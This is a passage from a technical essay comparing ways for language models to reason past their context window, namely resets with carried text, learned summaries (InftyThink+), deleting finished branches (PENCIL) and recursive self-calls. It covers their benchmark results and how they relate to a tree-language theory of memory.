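The models already had much of this ability before this training. Without any training on resets, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 37.2% of the AIME 2024 competition problems with resets, compared with 29.3% in a single 32,000-token context. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 64.1% with resets and 54.4% in a single context. Part of the gain probably comes from longer reasoning, since the single-context runs stopped improving at about 32,000 tokens. With much larger models, the two methods performed similarly. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-OSS 120B solved 161 with resets and 159 without, and Qwen3 30B solved 138 either way. These models repeat intermediate results often enough that the latest few thousand tokens usually contain what they need.

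The carried text can be even shorter. With rounds of 8,000 tokens, cutting the carried text from 7,000 tokens to 1,000 made almost no difference to the R1-Distill models, although Qwen3 did worse. The comparison does not include a case with no carried text, which would show how often a model succeeds just by starting again.

Rounds of 2,000 tokens were too short for models without special training. The models almost never reached a final answer within the limit, and their reasoning became longer. Training improved the 2,000-token version, but it performed worse than the others throughout.

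GPT-OSS and Qwen3 did about as well with resets as without on 7-by-7 crosswords, but did worse with resets on 14-by-14 ones. Aghajohari and colleagues suggest that the words found so far may not fit in the text carried across a reset. But a 14-by-14 grid has at most 196 letters, which would fit in a few hundred tokens. The models weren't trained with resets, so a likelier cause is that they didn't copy the grid into the carried text.

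### Writing a summary

In *InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the note is a separate piece of text. The model determines when to stop reasoning and write a summary. Its input for the next round is only the problem and this summary, which it later replaces with a new one. The summary is close to the memory state in the tree theorem, except that it is in ordinary language and the model determines its contents.

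Training has two stages. In the first, Yan and colleagues cut existing solutions to reasoning problems into segments of up to about 6,000 tokens. Another language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, summarised each segment in at most about 1,000 tokens, using the segment and the previous summary. The model in training learned to imitate these examples. At this stage the notes came from outside the model, as in the tree experiments, but they were written from the visible text alone, without access to hidden values.

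In the second stage, the model worked through problems in up to five rounds, using its own summaries, and received a reward if the final answer was correct. Every round of an attempt received the same reward. The next table shows the percentage of correct answers for R1-Distill 1.5B before and after this reinforcement learning, and for a version that kept all its reasoning in one context.

| Test | Full context, before → after | Summaries, before → after |
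|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (maths problems) | 86.2 → 89.6 | 86.5 → 91.6 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 26.7 → 38.8 | 29.5 → 50.9 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 24.5 → 31.0 | 27.9 → 35.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 29.4 → 29.8 | 32.3 → 37.5 |

The summarising model was also faster, averaging 100 seconds per problem compared with 149 for the full-context model, even though it wrote more tokens. But it had an advantage unrelated to the quality of its notes, because it could use up to ten rounds of 8,000 tokens in the tests, while the full-context model had to stop at 32,000. On the larger Qwen3-4B, its average lead over full context was only 1.6 points, compared with 6.7 on the smaller model.

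Swapping in another model's summaries gives better evidence about the notes themselves. Yan and colleagues had Qwen3-4B-Instruct write the summaries instead of the model solving the problems. Before the solving model's reinforcement learning, the swap raised its AIME 2024 score from 29.5% to 32.4%. Afterwards, the swap lowered the score from 50.9% to 48.4%. Scores on two other maths tests changed in the same directions. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, with 32 attempts at each, so chance could explain part of a 2.5-point difference. But the reversal on all three tests suggests that imitation had taught the model the format of a summary, and reward then taught it what to include.

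When the model summarized also mattered. Forcing the trained model to write a summary after every 5,000 tokens reduced its AIME 2024 score to 48.4%. A fixed interval can interrupt a calculation halfway, when the model has to write down more than it would a few lines later. The tree language has natural stopping points at the ends of large subtrees, where the memory state is shortest.

Yan and colleagues expect the method to help less on tasks that have no clear stages or in which each part depends on a continuous flow of meaning. Many long texts are like this. They also found that the initial imitation stage needs examples suited to the task, so a new kind of task may require new examples.

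### Erasing finished branches

A summary compresses everything at once, whereas a computer program usually keeps its unfinished tasks in a stack and discards the details of each task when it ends. PENCIL, by Yang and colleagues, works like such a program. Software deletes each marked stretch of reasoning but keeps its result, and one marked stretch can contain others.

The closest parallel to the tree language is a search through the possible values of a logical formula's variables. The model sets the first variable to true, then the second, and continues until it finds a solution or a contradiction. After a contradiction, it goes back and tries the other value. For ten variables, these choices form a tree with up to 1,024 leaves, but the model needs only the choices on its current path, of which there are at most ten. When a branch has no solution, the model can discard everything inside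 it. The tree algorithm likewise keeps only the hidden values on its current path.

PENCIL learns from traces that a conventional solver writes, which already contain the markers. For formulas with ten variables, deletion cut the longest context from 13,804 tokens to 2,507. The small transformer with deletion judged every test formula correctly, while one that kept its whole trace was right 50% of the time on a yes-or-no question. On the harder formulas with "for all" and "there exists", accuracy was 100% with deletion and 73% without it. Both methods scored at least 99% on ordinary formulas with up to six variables, so deletion helped only as the traces grew.

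*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) gives every subproblem its own context. A model can pause and call a fresh copy of itself, which receives only the text of the subproblem. The copy can make further calls before it returns an answer. The software adds this answer to the paused context and discards the rest of the copy's context. In PENCIL, by contrast, the unfinished outer problems stay in the context while the model works on an inner one.

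The theory of recursive models distinguishes the longest context the model has to read at any one time from the total length of all the paused contexts. To learn what a computer did at step t, the model can call itself with a question about step t − 1, and so on back to the start. Each context then holds only the input plus a number of tokens proportional to the logarithm of the running time. For a million steps, that logarithm is about 20.

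A recursive model with an active context of S tokens can solve any problem that takes up to about 2^S steps, provided that S is at least the length of the input. A method that keeps a single context of S tokens, even if it summarizes earlier text, can solve only the problems that a machine with about S memory cells can solve. Complexity theorists generally believe that this is a smaller set of problems.

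This is consistent with the rule that a model's window and memory state must together hold the necessary information, because the paused contexts are also memory, stored outside the window. There may be exponentially many of them, and the model may solve the same subproblems many times unless it saves the answers. In experiments, recursive models judged Go positions on a 4-by-4 board better than single-context models did, including in searches longer than those in training.

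A stack also prevents the copying errors that can corrupt a memory state, because the software keeps the outer contexts unchanged and the model never has to rewrite them.

To write a text, a recursive model would have to send its output directly to the reader instead of returning it to the context that made the call. Suppose each node of the Ising tree has its own context, which holds only the node's hidden value, its level and a count of its finished children. The context draws a child's value and calls a new context to write the leaves below that child, so the stack of contexts contains the path from the root to the current node. If each call returned its leaves, the contexts near the root would fill up with thousands of tokens, so the parent should receive only a signal that the branch is complete. That signal is enough in the tree language because, once a node's value is fixed, its finished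 branches don't affect the rest of the text. A logical search does have to pass results upwards, since a parent's answer depends on its children.

Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) come close to this arrangement in *Planning with Transformers*. Their small transformers use a stack as outside memory, reading one instruction at a time from the top and writing new instructions back. One of their tasks is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle where the player moves a pile of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The model replaces the instruction "move 20 disks from A to C" with three others: move 19 disks from A to B, move the largest disk from A to C, and move 19 disks from B to C.

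With 20 disks, the complete solution has 1,048,575 moves, but the stack never contains more than 39 instructions. The trained model solved puzzles of this size. An earlier version used numbered addresses instead of a stack to find its next instruction, and averaged 92% on puzzles with up to 15 disks. Most of its errors were in arithmetic with numbers that hadn't appeared in training. Addresses were also a weak point of the memory state in the tree language.

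### How closely these tasks match the theory

The Tower of Hanoi is unusual among these tasks because its output is long and a single illegal move makes all of it invalid. In the maths tests, the output is a single number. The reasoning before it may run to 100,000 tokens, but it can contradict itself repeatedly and still earn the full reward if the final number is right. These experiments show that models with a short memory can keep making progress on a problem, but they don't measure whether the reasoning is globally consistent.

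The programming tests have the same limitation. Reinforcement learning with summaries raised the score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, from 59.0% to 67.7%, while the full-context model's score rose from 57.0% to 60.4%. A program tests consistency better than a numerical answer does because its parts have to work together. But InftyThink+ writes its final answer in the last round, so it never has to make one function agree with another that it can no longer read.

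The memory requirements also differ. In the tree language, a coin toss decides the root, and if the model loses the result, the only remaining evidence is in the text. A maths problem determines its own answer, and Delethink and InftyThink+ keep the problem in the context throughout, so a model that loses an intermediate result can derive it again, though this takes extra time. But a model writing a novel can't work out from the original request which character it had chosen as the murderer.

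Training with rewards for correct answers also requires a note to preserve less information than the theory does. Yan and colleagues describe the ideal summary as one that keeps as little of the earlier reasoning as possible while keeping as much information as possible about whether the final answer will be correct. Since the answer is either correct or not, this information is at most one bit. By contrast, to sample a language exactly, the window and the memory state must preserve everything that the lost text reveals about all the text still to come.

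Rewarding consistency could eliminate the variety that the theory requires, since a model could get the reward by always writing the same all-red or all-plus text. Tsilivis and colleagues' parity experiments avoided this problem because each input had only one correct answer.

The notes in these systems are also large compared with the state needed for the tree language. The 4,096 tokens that Delethink carries over could hold about 68,000 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, over 3,000 times as much as the 20.7-bit state for a text of 6,561 leaves. The R1-Distill models needed no more than about 1,000 tokens, or 17,000 bits. Since the same 4,096 tokens were enough for traces of both 24,000 and 128,000 tokens, the required memory doesn't seem to grow in proportion to the reasoning. But we can't tell from a fixed limit this large whether the required memory grows as a logarithm, as a small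 power, or not at all.

The tree theory can't explain why a short window with notes sometimes does better than a full context, because an ideal predictor that sees the whole text gains nothing from notes. But real models use long contexts imperfectly. Aghajohari and colleagues suspect that their models reason better in short contexts because most of their early training used short texts. Yan and colleagues found that raising the token limit from 48,000 to 64,000 hardly increased the share of problems on which a full-context model finished its reasoning, and they think the model gets stuck repeating itself. In such cases, notes help by removing clutter as well as preserving information.

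A closer test could use the tree language again without the labels. The model would read a stretch of a true Ising text, write a note, lose access to the stretch and then predict the next one. Its reward would be the probability it gave to the tokens that followed. Always writing + would score badly because half of the texts have a negative root. After training, the model would generate texts using its own notes, and the experimenter would check whether the normalised variance of the leaves came close to 1,377. The same reward would work for novels and computer programs, where the true hidden values are unknown.
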